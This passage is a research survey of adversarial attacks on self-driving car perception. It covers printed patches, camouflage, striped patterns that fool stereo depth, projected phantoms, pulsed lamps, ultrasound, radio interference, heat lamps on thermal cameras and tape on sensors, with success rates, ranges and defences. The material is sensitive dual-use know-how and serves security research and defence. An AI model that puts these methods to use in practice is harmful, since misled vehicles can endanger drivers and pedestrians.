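The remaining option is a transfer attack, for which the attacker first needs a substitute model. The attacker can make one by copying the target's behaviour. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) sent synthetic images to a model hosted by the company MetaMind, recorded the labels it returned, and trained their own model on the images and labels. Of the adversarial examples they computed on this copy, 84.24% fooled the original. They found that the gradients of the two models were correlated, which would explain why a change that fools one tends to fool the other. Copying a car's model this way would run into the same trouble with queries, so a public model is a more realistic substitute. Wang, Xie and colleagues used public models in their tests on commercial sign readers, because the readers are closed-source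 and there was no effective general way to reverse-engineer them.

An attack's success on the substitute model is a poor predictor of its success on the target. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) computed perturbations on ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, and tested them on other classifiers. They limited the perturbations to 16/255.

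| Method | ResNet-50 itself | VGG-16, another convolutional network | ViT, a transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 49.2% | 54.6% | 11.9% |
| Plain repeated steps | 99.6% | 36.5% | 7.5% |
| GRA, a newer method designed to transfer | 97.5% | 84.6% | 46.3% |

Repeating the step doubled the success rate on ResNet-50 and lowered it on the other two models. The extra steps seem to exploit peculiarities of the substitute that the target doesn't share. Several newer methods counter this by averaging gradients over slightly different versions of the image, much as expectation over transformation averages over viewpoints. Conclusions based on older methods may therefore underestimate how well attacks transfer.

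In a paper mainly about detecting such attacks, Chen, Monteuuis and Petit measured transfer between models for driving scenes. They trained eleven models on the same driving dataset: six object detectors and five segmentation models, which mark the exact outline of each object. Each model has a backbone, the large first part of the network that turns pixels into features, and further layers that use these features for its task. The table shows how seven of the models performed when the perturbation was computed on one of them, the Faster R-CNN detector with a ResNet-50 backbone.

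| Model under test | Backbone | mAP before | mAP after | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN (the source) | ResNet-50 | 30.2 | 0.18 | 99% |
| Mask R-CNN (segmentation) | ResNet-50 | 19.8 | 1.5 | 92% |
| RetinaNet | ResNet-50 | 28.7 | 2.2 | 92% |
| Faster R-CNN | ResNet-101, a deeper version | 30.3 | 7.5 | 75% |
| RetinaNet | PVT, a transformer | 29.8 | 12.8 | 57% |
| Mask2Former (segmentation) | Swin-T, a transformer | 21.0 | 9.4 | 55% |
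| Faster R-CNN | Swin-T, a transformer | 31.8 | 17.0 | 47% |

The target's backbone affected the attack's success more than anything else about the target. A model with the same backbone but a different task lost nearly all of its score, while a detector of the same design with a different backbone kept more than half. An attacker who knows which backbone a car uses, and can get a similar model, may do almost as well as one who has the parameters of the car's model.

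An attacker who knows the target detector can also use a fainter perturbation. Against the detector with the unfamiliar backbone, a perturbation limited to 16/255 removed 47% of the score. The earlier figures for the ResNet-50 detector suggest that an attacker with full knowledge could do similar damage with a limit slightly above 4/255. This comparison is rough because it involves two different detectors.

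The experiment probably overstates what an attacker who knows only the backbone can do. All eleven models were trained on the same dataset, and models with the same backbone often start from the same public parameters. A carmaker that trains on its own images might have a model less similar to the attacker's. The perturbations were also digital and covered the whole image. mAP is an average over many objects, so we can't tell from even a 47% loss whether the detector would miss a particular stop sign.

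The success of a transferred patch also depends on the type of model. In *AdvSerial* (2026), which attacks roadside pedestrian detectors, a patch computed on YOLOv5 succeeded 87.05% of the time against YOLOv2, but patches computed on YOLO models succeeded only 3.81% to 29.90% of the time against Faster R-CNN. Patches computed on D-DETR, a transformer-based detector, succeeded about 74% of the time against YOLO models, while patches computed on YOLO models succeeded 16.19% to 61.90% of the time against D-DETR. An attacker who doesn't know the target model can therefore improve the odds by choosing a good substitute or by computing one pattern against several substitutes at once. The odds may still be poor against an unknown commercial system, since the transferred attacks that Wang, Xie and colleagues tried on commercial cars succeeded only 6.67% of the time overall.

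## What can printed patterns and placed objects do?

An attacker who has computed a pattern still has to get it in front of a camera. The cheapest way is to print it and put it on a sign, the road, a car or an object at the kerb. Its location largely determines which error the vision system makes and whether the attacker needs access to the thing they want to hide.

### Signs, pedestrians and vehicles

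The sign stickers of 2017 only had to fool a classifier that received images already cropped to the sign. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues attacked detectors instead. They computed patterns with full knowledge of YOLOv2, then either covered a stop sign with a poster of an altered stop sign or put stickers on it. Outdoors, YOLOv2 missed the sign in 72.5% of video frames with the poster and 63.5% with the stickers. The poster also fooled Faster R-CNN, which they had not used to compute it, in 85.9% of frames in the laboratory and 40.2% outdoors.

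A detector that misses a sign in 63.5% of frames still finds it in the other 36.5%, and a tracker may need only a few of those to confirm the sign is there. In later tests on commercial sign readers, attacks succeeded far less often.

To hide a pedestrian, an attacker normally has to put the pattern on the pedestrian. *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé, 2019) showed that a person could often hide from the YOLOv2 detector by holding a printed card in front of their body. Someone might do this to avoid surveillance, but on a road they would be putting themselves in danger. To hurt someone else, an attacker would have to get that person to wear the pattern without knowing what it does. Making a false pedestrian appear seems easier, since the pattern can go on any object.

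Vehicles offer more room for a pattern, and their owners can decorate them as they like. But a patch on the tailgate is visible only from behind, so researchers have increasingly used camouflage that covers the whole car. Hiding a car from other cars' vision systems puts its driver at risk of being hit, which probably limits who would want to do it. A driver would have a more plausible motive for using the pattern in *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion*, which makes other cars brake.

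### Lane markings

An attacker may choose to put a pattern on the road surface because nobody guards it. In *Dirty Road Can Attack*, Sato, Shen and colleagues (2021) designed patches that resemble dirt on the road and make a lane-centring system steer the car out of its lane. They had full knowledge of the lane-centring model they attacked, which was the one in OpenPilot. These patches were harder to compute than a pattern for a sign, because each steering error moves the car and changes the next camera image. The researchers therefore had to allow for the path the car would take under attack.

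The researchers tested the patches on 80 scenarios built from recordings of real drives. The attack succeeded in more than 97.5% of them and took 0.9 seconds on average, less than a driver typically needs to react. In a simulator, the attacked car crashed every time. For the test on a real vehicle, the researchers fed recorded attack results into its software instead of driving it over a patch. The study shows that a wrong lane estimate can steer a car off course, but it gives weaker evidence that a printed patch on a real road would produce that estimate.

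An attacker can add a false lane line with much less material. In 2019 researchers at Tencent's Keen Security Lab reported that three small stickers on the ground had led a Tesla on Autopilot towards the oncoming lane.

### Distance estimates and repeating stripes

The large distance errors in OpenPilot described earlier came from digital changes to the image. Physical attacks on models that estimate distance from a single camera have been more limited. *Physical 3D Adversarial Attacks against Monocular Depth Estimation in Autonomous Driving* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2024) reports that flat patches disturbed the estimate only in a small area and failed from many viewpoints. The paper instead presents a texture that covers the whole surface of an object.

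Systems with two cameras side by side have a different weakness. A nearby object appears at clearly different horizontal positions in the two images, while a distant object appears at almost the same position in both. Stereo matching software takes a small piece of the left image, searches along the same row of the right image for the best match, and measures how far the piece has shifted. This shift, the disparity, gives the distance:

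Z = f × B / d

Here Z is the distance, f the focal length in pixels, B the spacing between the cameras and d the disparity in pixels.

Stripes make the search ambiguous. *DepthVanish* (2025) expresses this with a matching cost C(x, d), which measures how badly the piece at position x in the left image matches the piece shifted by d in the right one:

C(x, d) ≈ C(x, d + n × s), for any whole number n

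The software chooses the shift at which the two images match best, but if the pattern repeats every s pixels, several shifts match almost equally well because each stripe looks like the next. Suppose f × B is 80, so that a car 10 metres away has a disparity of 8 pixels, and s is 4. If the software matches one repeat too far along, it gets a disparity of 12 pixels and places the car at 6.7 metres. If it matches one repeat too early, it gets 4 pixels and places the car at 20 metres. The same error in pixels changes the estimated distance much more when it makes an obstacle seem farther away than when it makes it seem closer.

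Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (*Illusion of Depth*, 2026) showed that an attacker can use this ambiguity to control the estimated distance of a real obstacle quite finely. They trace the weakness to how stereo cameras sample the scene into pixels and how they are calibrated. Small errors from these steps presumably make a wrong match score slightly better than the right one.

The attack requires no expertise in machine learning. The attacker uses a simple repeating pattern instead of a computed one, so they don't have to obtain the target model, send it thousands of queries or hope that a pattern made for a substitute model also works on the target. Causing a particular distance error probably still requires some knowledge of the cameras, but causing any large error may require very little.

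Bhupathiraju and colleagues tested the attack on two widely used matching algorithms, three deep learning models, a model that combines stereo images with lidar, and two commercial stereo cameras. On one of the cameras, the ZED2, it could make an obstacle appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer than it was. An obstacle that seems too close can cause sudden braking, but one that seems too far away is probably more dangerous because the car may brake too late.

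The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes how researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, making part of it seem closer. In their driving test, half a second of the attack was enough to trigger emergency braking in a popular autonomous driving framework. In the driving simulator CARLA, the attack was feasible at speeds of up to 40 km/h, at which a car covers about 5.6 metres in half a second. A printed pattern could presumably have the same effect, though its contrast would depend on the light.

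Other studies disagree about how well plain repetition works. In a test in *DepthVanish*, a patch with a simply repeated pattern hardly changed the estimated distance, which was 7.1 metres when the true distance was 7 metres. *DepthVanish* therefore optimises the intervals in the pattern. But *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025), which searched for effective patterns on several models, found that repeated blocks disrupt the early stage of matching. The patterns it found also transferred well to unseen models. Perhaps repetition works only when its spacing suits the cameras and the distance.

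Bhupathiraju and colleagues found existing defences ineffective and proposed one that uses the similarity scores stereo matching already produces to detect and suppress false distances while the system is running. The scores should help because a repeating pattern is likely to produce several candidate matches with nearly equal scores. For traditional algorithms, the defence is a software change that recognises repeated patterns and prevents the system from selecting the wrong distance. For learned models, the researchers modified the models to respond differently to such patterns. They tested the approach in simulation and with a real vehicle and sensors. Patterns with optimised intervals, like those in *DepthVanish*, might be a harder test for the defence than plain stripes.

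The defence would be useful even if nobody carried out the attack. Sara Rampazzi, who led the research, told the university that the same errors can occur naturally, for example with the stripes of a fence.

Besides repetition, visual illusions and camouflage can also mislead stereo matching. *3D Visual Illusion Depth Estimation* (2025) found stereo methods highly susceptible to visual illusions and corrected the results with a large vision-language model, which adds general knowledge about scenes. In *Cheating Stereo Matching*, Zhao, Huai and colleagues (2026) covered a whole target with camouflage that makes it blend into its background in the estimated distances.

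### The overhead map

Many newer systems combine images from several cameras into one map of the surroundings seen from above, called a bird's-eye view. The model extracts features from each image, places them on the map, and detects objects there instead of in each image separately. A pattern may appear in two cameras at once from different angles, and it must still work after the model combines the two views.

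Lyu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception*, designed a whole-car camouflage for this kind of model. Earlier attacks mostly tried to lower the detector's confidence that the car was there. Lyu and colleagues instead adjusted the camouflage to make the map of a scene with the car resemble the map of the same scene without it. The attack had almost no effect when they compared the entire maps, because the car took up only about 3% of the area, but it worked when they compared only the area around the car.

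The researchers computed the camouflage in simulation with full access to one model, BEVFormer-base. The model's average precision for the car fell from 61.8 with normal paint to 19.1 with the camouflage. The best of the earlier camouflages, which other researchers had designed for single-camera detectors, reduced it only to 55.9.

Lyu and colleagues then printed the camouflage, stuck it onto a full-size Audi, and photographed the car with six cameras from various distances and directions. They did the same with one of the earlier camouflages. The table shows how often each model failed to detect a camouflaged car that it had detected in normal paint.

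| Model under test | Earlier camouflage | New camouflage |
|---|---|---|
| BEVFormer-base (used to compute the new camouflage) | 30.0% | 49.6% |
| BEVFormer-small | 29.5% | 47.0% |
| BEVDet | 42.8% | 64.4% |
| BEVDet, with a different training procedure | 35.0% | 42.1% |

The new camouflage transferred well, but the figures for the earlier one suggest that part of the effect may have little to do with bird's-eye-view models. Lyu and colleagues didn't test an arbitrary bright pattern on the real car, so it isn't clear how much any unusual paint job would have achieved. They also counted a car as lost if the model's box didn't overlap enough with its true position, which is less serious than missing the car altogether. They didn't use these images to control a self-driving vehicle.

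Further training on images of the camouflaged car fully restored BEVFormer-base, to 61.5. BEVFormer-small, which scored 72.1 with normal paint and 28.5 under attack, recovered only to 47.9. The training images showed the same camouflage as the test, so even the full recovery is little evidence of how the model would handle a new pattern.

Camouflage requires access to the car that the attacker wants to hide. An attacker can avoid this by placing a poster on the road that makes a detector report a car where there is none. Wang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats! Road-Style Adversarial Creation Attack for Visual 3D Detection*, created AdvRoad posters, which look like ordinary road surface. They trained a generator, a network that produces images, to make posters that cause a detector to report a vehicle and that a second network mistakes for real road surface.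 For comparison, they tried random patterns, photographs of real vehicles and posters optimised without regard to appearance. They inserted each poster digitally into street images and counted how often the detector reported a false vehicle within two metres of the poster's centre.

| On the road | False vehicles, range across six detectors |
|---|---|
| No poster | 1.2–1.5% |
| Random pattern | 1.4–8.0% |
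| Photograph of a real vehicle | 6.3–45.1% |
| AdvRoad poster | 37.3–62.6% |
| Poster optimised without disguise | 82.6–92.7% |

An ordinary photograph of a vehicle succeeded 45.1% of the time on one detector, surprisingly close to AdvRoad's 49.1%, and it takes no more skill to use than stripes do.

Two choices make the AdvRoad figures look more threatening than they are. The researchers counted any detection with a confidence above 0.1, including ones a working car might well discard. They also used the target model to adapt each poster to its scene. Without this adaptation, randomly chosen posters reached only 23.4% on the detector where AdvRoad reached 62.6%.

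An object beside the road can also interfere with the detection of real cars that the attacker never touches. *SABER* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) tested this by adding a patterned cylinder about two metres tall to street images, next to a parked or moving vehicle. It repeated the test with a plain grey cylinder to separate the effect of the pattern from that of an obstruction. One detector, BEVDet, scored a mean average precision of 30.9 without any cylinders, 27.5 with grey ones and 16.0 with patterned ones. Changing only the cylinder's shape had almost no effect, so the colours caused nearly all of the further drop.

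Li and colleagues think the models rely too much on which objects usually appear together. The optimised patterns give this explanation some support. The cylinder computed for BEVFormer had markings that resembled pedestrians, and a cube computed for BEVDet had shapes like traffic cones.

In the main experiment, though, the cylinders stood only ten centimetres from the cars they affected, with up to 15 in a scene. When the researchers placed cylinders at random 7 to 27 metres from the camera car, one patterned cylinder made BEVDet miss 17.5% of the vehicles it had detected with plain cylinders, and ten made it miss 79.3%. An attacker would find it hard to place ten patterned cylinders unnoticed.

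Li and colleagues also printed a cylinder and photographed it in still scenes, moving one camera between six positions to imitate a car's six cameras. They reported examples but no success rate. In one example, the model misplaced a real car. In another, it added a car that wasn't there, and when they turned the cylinder in place, the model labelled it as two pedestrians. In one case, the cylinder disturbed detection in a camera view that didn't include it, which can happen because all the cameras contribute to the same map.

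The attackers in all three studies had full access to an open research model, and results varied against models they had not used to make their patterns. AdvRoad posters chosen using one detector succeeded 25.5% of the time against a related detector with the same backbone, but only 2.4% in the least successful test. A cylinder pattern computed on BEVDet lowered BEVFormer's score from 34.0 to 28.3, while one computed on BEVFormer lowered it to 16.5. None of the studies tested a carmaker's own model.

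### Limits on physical attacks

Light has a large effect on printed patterns. Wang, He and colleagues printed an AdvRoad poster on banner fabric and tested it against a detector they had trained for their own camera:

| Condition | False vehicle detected |
|---|---|
| Sunlit | 49.4% of 344 images |
| Partly covered | 43.8% of 210 |
| Wrinkled | 40.2% of 256 |
| Shaded | 28.3% of 276 |
| Indoors | 19.5% of 292 |

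Wrinkling or partly covering the poster mostly moved the false vehicle, whereas changes in overall colour could make it disappear. The researchers didn't test the poster at night or in rain and expected it to work poorly in those conditions.

An attack's effect also depends on the distance and direction of the object. In one direction in Lyu and colleagues' simulations, camouflage had no effect on BEVFormer-base's detection of a car at 15 metres (average precision 64.1) but hid the car almost completely at 40 metres (average precision 0.1).

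The AdvRoad posters were designed to work when the car was 7 to 10 metres away. At 30 mph, a car crosses those three metres in about 0.2 seconds, which gives a tracker only a few frames to establish the false vehicle. In slow traffic the tracker would have more time, but a sudden stop would also be less dangerous.

A larger pattern fills more of the image, and larger posters succeeded more often against one detector. A poster of 1.5 by 3 metres succeeded 31.3% of the time, one of 2 by 4 metres 62.6%, and one of 2 by 5 metres 67.6%. Going from 4 to 5 metres long helped little because the far end of a poster lying on the road looks very short to the camera. Small patches had little effect on the overhead map in Lyu and colleagues' simulations, where BEVFormer-base still scored 60.1 for a car carrying one. But the University of Florida reports that a small, well-placed pattern can be enough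 to mislead stereo matching.

Li and colleagues blame inaccurate printed colours for most of the gap between their digital and physical results, and suggest replacing the print with a cylindrical electronic display. The display would make the object more expensive and conspicuous. With camouflage, a flat print also deforms when stuck to a curved car body, and a pattern designed for one type of car has to be recomputed for another.

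Making a pattern less noticeable usually makes it less effective. The road-style posters succeeded much less often than the undisguised ones, and their fainter patterns were more sensitive to printing errors. But they were harder to defend against. After the researchers trained the detectors further on examples of the posters, the undisguised poster succeeded less than 2% of the time and the varied road-style posters about 20%. The researchers measured the disguise with software that scores how similar two images look, which doesn't establish how many drivers or road workers would notice a four-metre sheet of fabric on the road. Stripes may need no disguise, since people are used to seeing them on fences, barriers and the backs of lorries.

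## What can light, sound and interference do to the camera?

A printed pattern changes the scene and depends on the camera to record it accurately. An attacker can also change the light on the scene, or interfere with the camera so that it records an ordinary sign or pedestrian incorrectly. Attackers most often use light, but they can also use ultrasound, radio waves, heat or a piece of tape.

### How a camera makes an image

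A lens focuses light from the scene onto a sensor, a grid of tiny light meters. Each meter collects light for a short time, called the exposure. A longer exposure or stronger light gives a brighter pixel, until the meter is full and can't register any more. Most sensors have a rolling shutter, which reads one row of pixels after another, so the bottom of the image shows the scene slightly later than the top.

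No single exposure suits both headlights and dark clothing, so many cameras take several exposures in quick succession and merge them into one high-dynamic-range (HDR) image. Some also have a stabiliser, which measures shaking with motion sensors and shifts the lens or the image to cancel it. The image sensor's electronics send the pixel values to a processor, which adjusts colour and contrast before the vision model receives the image.

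These steps work only if the light stays the same from one row or exposure to the next, the motion sensors respond only to motion, and the wires carry only the camera's own signal. An attacker can break each of these conditions.

### Phantoms, shadows and reflections

Some attacks with light leave the camera working normally. If someone projects a pedestrian onto the road, the camera records the figure correctly, but the vision model mistakes the flat picture for a solid object. Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues showed this on commercial systems in *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020). A Tesla Model X slowed down for a projected pedestrian. It also stopped for a stop sign that appeared in a digital billboard's video for less than half a second. An eighth of a second was enough to make a Mobileye driver-assistance unit read a false sign.

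The attacker doesn't need to know the model, because the phantom looks like the real object. A projector needs dim surroundings and a surface ahead of the car. A driver may notice a figure projected on the road but could easily miss one shown in a few frames of an advert. The Tesla reacted even though it also had a forward radar, perhaps because ignoring a real pedestrian would be a worse mistake than reacting to a phantom. Tesla has since replaced much of its driving software, so these results are weak evidence of how its current cars would react.

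An attacker can also use sunlight, which is cheaper than a projector. In *Shadows can be Dangerous* (2022), Zhong, Liu and colleagues cast a shadow of a computed shape onto a road sign, and a sign classifier misread more than 95% of the frames from a moving camera. *RFLA* (2023) describes a similar attack that reflects light onto an object using a mirror and coloured transparent sheets. People would probably ignore a shadow on a sign. But both studies mainly attacked classifiers, not detectors, and the attacker has to keep adjusting the shadow or mirror as the sun moves.

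People can't see infrared light, but many camera sensors respond to it unless a filter blocks it. In *Invisible Reflections*, Sato, Bhupathiraju and colleagues used this difference to attack sign recognition by reflecting infrared laser light off the sign. The attack succeeded in at least 80.5% of outdoor tests with a moving vehicle. It works only if the camera lacks an effective infrared filter, so a carmaker could block it by fitting one, though this would make the camera somewhat less sensitive at night.

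A reflective patch sends light back towards its source, as the surface of a road sign does, so its pattern appears when the victim's headlights shine on it and the attacker needs no lamp. *Trapped by Their Own Light* (Tsuruoka, Sato and colleagues, 2025) reports success rates of at least 93.4% in moving tests at 35 metres, and at least 60% against commercial sign readers. The second figure is far above the 6.67% that Wang, Xie and colleagues found for transferred attacks on commercial cars, though the two studies ran different tests. Participants in a user study found the patched signs almost as inconspicuous as untouched ones. A driver may still see the pattern at night, since the driver's eyes are close to the headlights.

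Reflective material can cause problems even when nobody intends it to. Kellerhoff (2026), in *Notbremsassistenten*, reports tests by the German motoring club ADAC in which several emergency braking systems reacted too late to reflective strips in the dark, although the strips make people easier for drivers to see. Kellerhoff suggests that the systems may have had difficulty both capturing the image and recognising a person in it.

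### Flickering and pulsed light

A lamp that flickers very fast looks steady to a person, but it can leave stripes across the image from a rolling-shutter camera, which reads some rows while the lamp is on and others while it is off. If the lamp goes on and off ten times while the sensor reads one frame, the image has about ten bright stripes. With coloured lamps, an attacker can also choose the colours of the stripes.

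GhostStripe, an attack system by Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), uses LEDs to put such stripes on a traffic sign in the camera image that people can't see on the sign itself. In *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles*, they report that a passing test vehicle classified the sign as the same wrong type in up to 94% of frames.

Keeping the error stable is the difficult part. If the flicker drifts relative to the camera's frames, the stripes move up or down the sign, and the model's output may change from frame to frame. The sign also covers more rows of the image as the car gets closer. GhostStripe therefore tracks the approaching vehicle and adjusts the lamp's timing. A second version gets the timing from a device that someone must first attach to the power wire of the car's camera. The lamps are ordinary, but their control system is much harder to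 set up than a sticker.

HDR cameras offer a target that requires less precise timing. Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026), in *Lights, Camera, Attack*, point a pulsing lamp at the camera so that some exposures receive much more of its light than others. For a given exposure, the extra light is roughly

Q = E × t

where E is the strength of the lamp's light at the camera and t is the total time the lamp is on during that exposure. Domeke and colleagues cite one sensor design with a long exposure of 43 milliseconds and a short one of 0.043. A series of brief pulses would add light to the long exposure and usually miss the short one. The merging software then has to combine two conflicting records of the same scene.

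The attacker doesn't need to know the merging method or match the camera's timing exactly, but does need to be close and aim well:

E ≈ κ × P × g(θ) / r²

P is the lamp's power, r is its distance from the camera, g(θ) describes how the beam weakens when it points θ degrees away from the camera, and κ covers fixed optical factors. Moving the lamp from 3 to 30 metres away cuts the light reaching the camera to a hundredth. In simulation, the effect dropped sharply beyond about 10 metres. At night, with the lamp 4 metres away, raising its power tenfold increased the darkening of the image from 15% to 80%. In simulated daylight, the same increase made almost no difference.

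Domeke and colleagues also tested seven cameras indoors from two metres away, including one without HDR. They compared the pulses with steady light and with random flashing to separate the effect of timing from that of brightness. Under the pulses, half the frames from an iPhone 16 Pro and a third of those from a Wyze home security camera were at least 80% darker than under steady light. The Wyze camera switched on its own spotlight or infrared lamp in all ten trials with the pulses, and in none with steady light or random flashing. Several other cameras produced brighter images. In the camera without HDR, 27% of frames were at least 50% darker than under steady light, but only 1% were at least 80% darker. HDR merging therefore seems to explain the nearly black frames better than the milder disturbances.

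Even modest surrounding light weakened the effect. On the iPhone, the pulses changed the typical brightness by about 60 units in complete darkness but only about 6 at 27 lux, roughly the level of a well-lit street, so the attack would work better on an unlit country road than in a city centre.

The only test in a car used a parked vehicle running OpenPilot, with the lamp three metres directly in front of the camera. The area around a traffic cone was at least 50% darker in 23% of frames. A speed-limit sign and a pedestrian became brighter, with glare around them. OpenPilot's display normally showed a red path when an object blocked the way, but showed no path during the attack. Domeke and colleagues didn't observe OpenPilot's internal detections or plans, so the missing path doesn't show that the car would have hit anything.

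This attack would be hard to repeat against a moving car, which would cover those three metres in a fraction of a second. A lamp on the back of a vehicle ahead could stay in view much longer, but only slow traffic would bring it that close, and the driver behind would see a bright light. Cameras that capture bright and dark detail at the same moment should resist this attack. For other cameras, Domeke and colleagues propose discarding an inconsistent exposure before merging the rest.

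Lasers can deliver more light from farther away, but the attacker has to keep them on target. Earlier laser attacks required constant adjustment, according to a summary of *Blinded by the Beam* (Solanki, Amiri and colleagues, 2026). The paper studies fixed laser light, which needs less adjustment but still degrades object recognition and the combination of camera and lidar data.

### Sound and electromagnetic interference

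Sound at the right pitch can vibrate the microscopic moving parts in a stabiliser's motion sensors, so the sensors register shaking when the camera is still. The stabiliser then corrects for movement that never happened and blurs the image. In *Poltergeist* (2021), Ji, Cheng and colleagues did this with ultrasound, which people can't hear. With a smartphone camera in a moving vehicle, the blur nearly always hid the target object from the object-detection model. It made the model detect a false object, or the wrong kind of object, in fewer than half of their attempts.

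Hiding an object is easier than making a false one appear, because many different blurs can destroy an outline but few will produce a new one that resembles a car. The test's results apply more to phones than to cars, since a car camera fixed behind the windscreen may have no stabiliser. If it has one, the ultrasound still has to reach it through the glass or housing and despite the wind.

Electromagnetic interference can corrupt part of the image data as it travels from the sensor to the processor, because the wires between them can pick up radio waves like an antenna. In *GlitchHiker*, Jiang, Ji and colleagues (2023) used this effect to cause coloured bands in the images of eight commercial camera systems. A single band could be enough to hide an object from a detector or make it report one that isn't there. *The Heat is On*, by Bhupathiraju, Xie and colleagues, cites another study in which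 interference caused data errors in thermal cameras or stopped their data altogether.

Jiang and colleagues' equipment worked from at most 30 centimetres away. At three metres, an attacker would need roughly a hundred times the power, even under favourable assumptions. The transmitter would have to be on the car or almost touching it, where a person might well notice it, although they would not notice the radio waves. An attacker with that much access could cover the camera instead, but interference can start later and stop again.

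### Heat sources and thermal cameras

Some automated vehicles also carry thermal cameras, which record the heat radiation from objects and help to detect pedestrians in darkness and fog. *The Heat is On* (February 2026), by a group including Bhupathiraju and Sara Rampazzi, describes three weaknesses in how these cameras produce an image. The group exploited all three with a 20-dollar heat lamp. People can't see the lamp's radiation and can feel it only within about a metre.

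The first weakness is in the contrast adjustment. A thermal camera must fit a wide range of heat readings into 256 levels of brightness. In some scenes it does this almost linearly:

I' = α × 255 × (I − I_min) / (I_max − I_min)

I is a pixel's original reading, I' is its new brightness, I_min and I_max are the lowest and highest readings in the image, and α is a constant, 0.83 for one of the cameras. If the readings run from 0 to 25, a pedestrian with a reading of 20 gets a brightness of about 169. If a lamp with a reading of 225 then enters the view, the pedestrian's brightness falls to about 19, although the pedestrian is as warm as before. The lamp can be anywhere in the image because the adjustment applies to every pixel.

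The lamp reduced a pedestrian's brightness by 91% from two metres away and by 50% from 20 metres. In a driving test, a car started 50 metres from a pedestrian standing beside the lamp and approached at 40 km/h. With images from a FLIR Boson camera, all three detectors missed the pedestrian 100% of the time. With images from a third camera, which used a different contrast method, the detectors missed the pedestrian in 43% to 78% of cases.

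The attack should work on many streets, but not all. In one of the stationary tests, the researchers set the Boson camera to adjust contrast linearly, to imitate a scene with widely varying temperatures. They estimate that 19% to 61% of the images in three public datasets would trigger linear adjustment at one typical setting.

The second weakness lets an attacker create false obstacles. A thermal sensor's readings drift over time, so the camera recalibrates itself every few minutes by estimating an error for each pixel and subtracting it from later images. If a hot object is in view just before this happens, the camera partly treats its heat as an error. After the object is gone, the camera keeps subtracting that error, which leaves a dark shape in the image until the next calibration. The researchers gave the lamp a human outline. In drives of 500 metres at 40 km/h, detectors reported a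 false pedestrian in at least 91.8% of cases with one camera and at least 55.1% with the Boson.

To prepare this attack, the researchers held the lamp half a metre from two of the cameras and three metres from the Boson, for anywhere from a few seconds to more than a minute. An attacker would probably have to do this at a red light or while the car was parked. But the car could brake for the false pedestrian minutes later and hundreds of metres away, so an investigator at the scene would not find the lamp.

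The third weakness is reflections inside the lens. An ordinary camera shows a reflection as a vague spot, whereas a thermal camera can preserve the shape of the heat source, so a lamp with a human outline produces a second human figure elsewhere in the image. Detectors often classified this figure as a pedestrian, but the lamp had to be within one or two metres. On a vehicle moving at only 2.5 km/h, the success rate fell to between 24% and 76%, depending on the detector.

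Adding an ordinary camera reduced the problem but didn't solve it. The researchers inserted the measured effects into thermal images from a public dataset and left the matching ordinary images unchanged. In one model that combines both kinds of image, the score for detecting pedestrians fell by 0.80 from at least 0.94, on a scale from 0 to 1. In another, it fell by only 0.31. The effect evidently depends heavily on how a system weighs the two cameras. In the driving tests, detectors processed the recorded images and didn't control the car.

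Heat sources already in the environment can cause the same errors without an attacker, according to the University of Florida's *Thermal cameras used in drones and robots can be tricked by heat* (2026). The researchers also developed filters for the misleading signals.

### Film or tape on the lens

An attacker who can touch the car can interfere with a camera or lidar by putting a special tape over it, without a lamp or transmitter. Researchers from Munich presented this attack in August 2026 in *Perspective-Shift Attacks Against Optical Perception Sensors*. Laskov (2026), in *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches*, points out that both sensors are accessible from outside and that few owners check them for tape.

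The attack's name suggests that the tape bends the incoming light, so that objects appear in the wrong direction. A shift of one degree would move an object 30 metres away sideways by about half a metre, and a shift of three degrees would move it by about 1.6 metres, nearly half the width of a lane. The error would affect any vision model, however well trained, because objects would be in the wrong place in the image itself. If the attacker taped only one sensor, the camera and the lidar would place objects in different positions, which might expose the attack. Taping both could make objects appear in the same wrong position on each sensor.

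An inconspicuous film on the sensors can be enough to cause serious accidents, according to Elektronikpraxis' *Autonome Fahrzeuge gegen Cyberangriffe schützen* (2026), which covers research at the Technical University of Munich. This is plausible, but Laskov gives no success rate, range or driving result to show how likely such an accident is. Scratches on the lens also matter because they spread bright lights into streaks and look like ordinary wear.

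### Advantages and drawbacks compared with printed patterns

The table compares the attacks. Some of the entries on what people would notice are judgements, since few of the studies asked anyone.

| Attack | Equipment and position | Would a person notice? | Main error | Moving vehicle tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projected or displayed phantom | Projector or billboard, with a surface ahead of the car | Perhaps not, if brief | False object or sign | Yes, production cars |
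| Shadow or reflected light | Card or mirror near the sign | Would probably ignore it | Misread sign | Moving camera, for shadows |
| Infrared laser | Laser with a clear line to the sign | No | Misread sign | Yes |
| Reflective patch | Reflective material on the sign | Probably not | Missed or misread sign | Yes |
| Flickering LEDs | Lamps near the sign, timing equipment | Not the stripes | Misread sign | Yes |
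| Pulsed light | Strong lamp within a few metres of the camera | Yes, as a bright light | Dark, washed-out or glaring image | No, parked |
| Ultrasound | Ultrasonic speaker near the camera | No | Blur that hides objects | Yes, with a phone camera |
| Electromagnetic interference | Transmitter within 30 cm | Only the transmitter | Coloured bands | No |
| Heat lamp, to hide a pedestrian | Cheap lamp at the roadside | Only the lamp | Missed pedestrian | Yes, at 40 km/h |
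| Heat lamp, to create a pedestrian | Cheap lamp within 3 m | Only the lamp | False pedestrian | Yes, up to 40 km/h |
| Film or tape | Tape on the sensor | Only on inspection | Probably shifted objects | Unclear |

Unlike a printed patch, a lamp or projector may leave no evidence at the scene, though the car's own recordings may contain the stripes or the phantom. But the attacker usually has to get the aim, timing or distance right. Like printed patterns, the reflective patch and the tape need no operator but remain at the scene as evidence.

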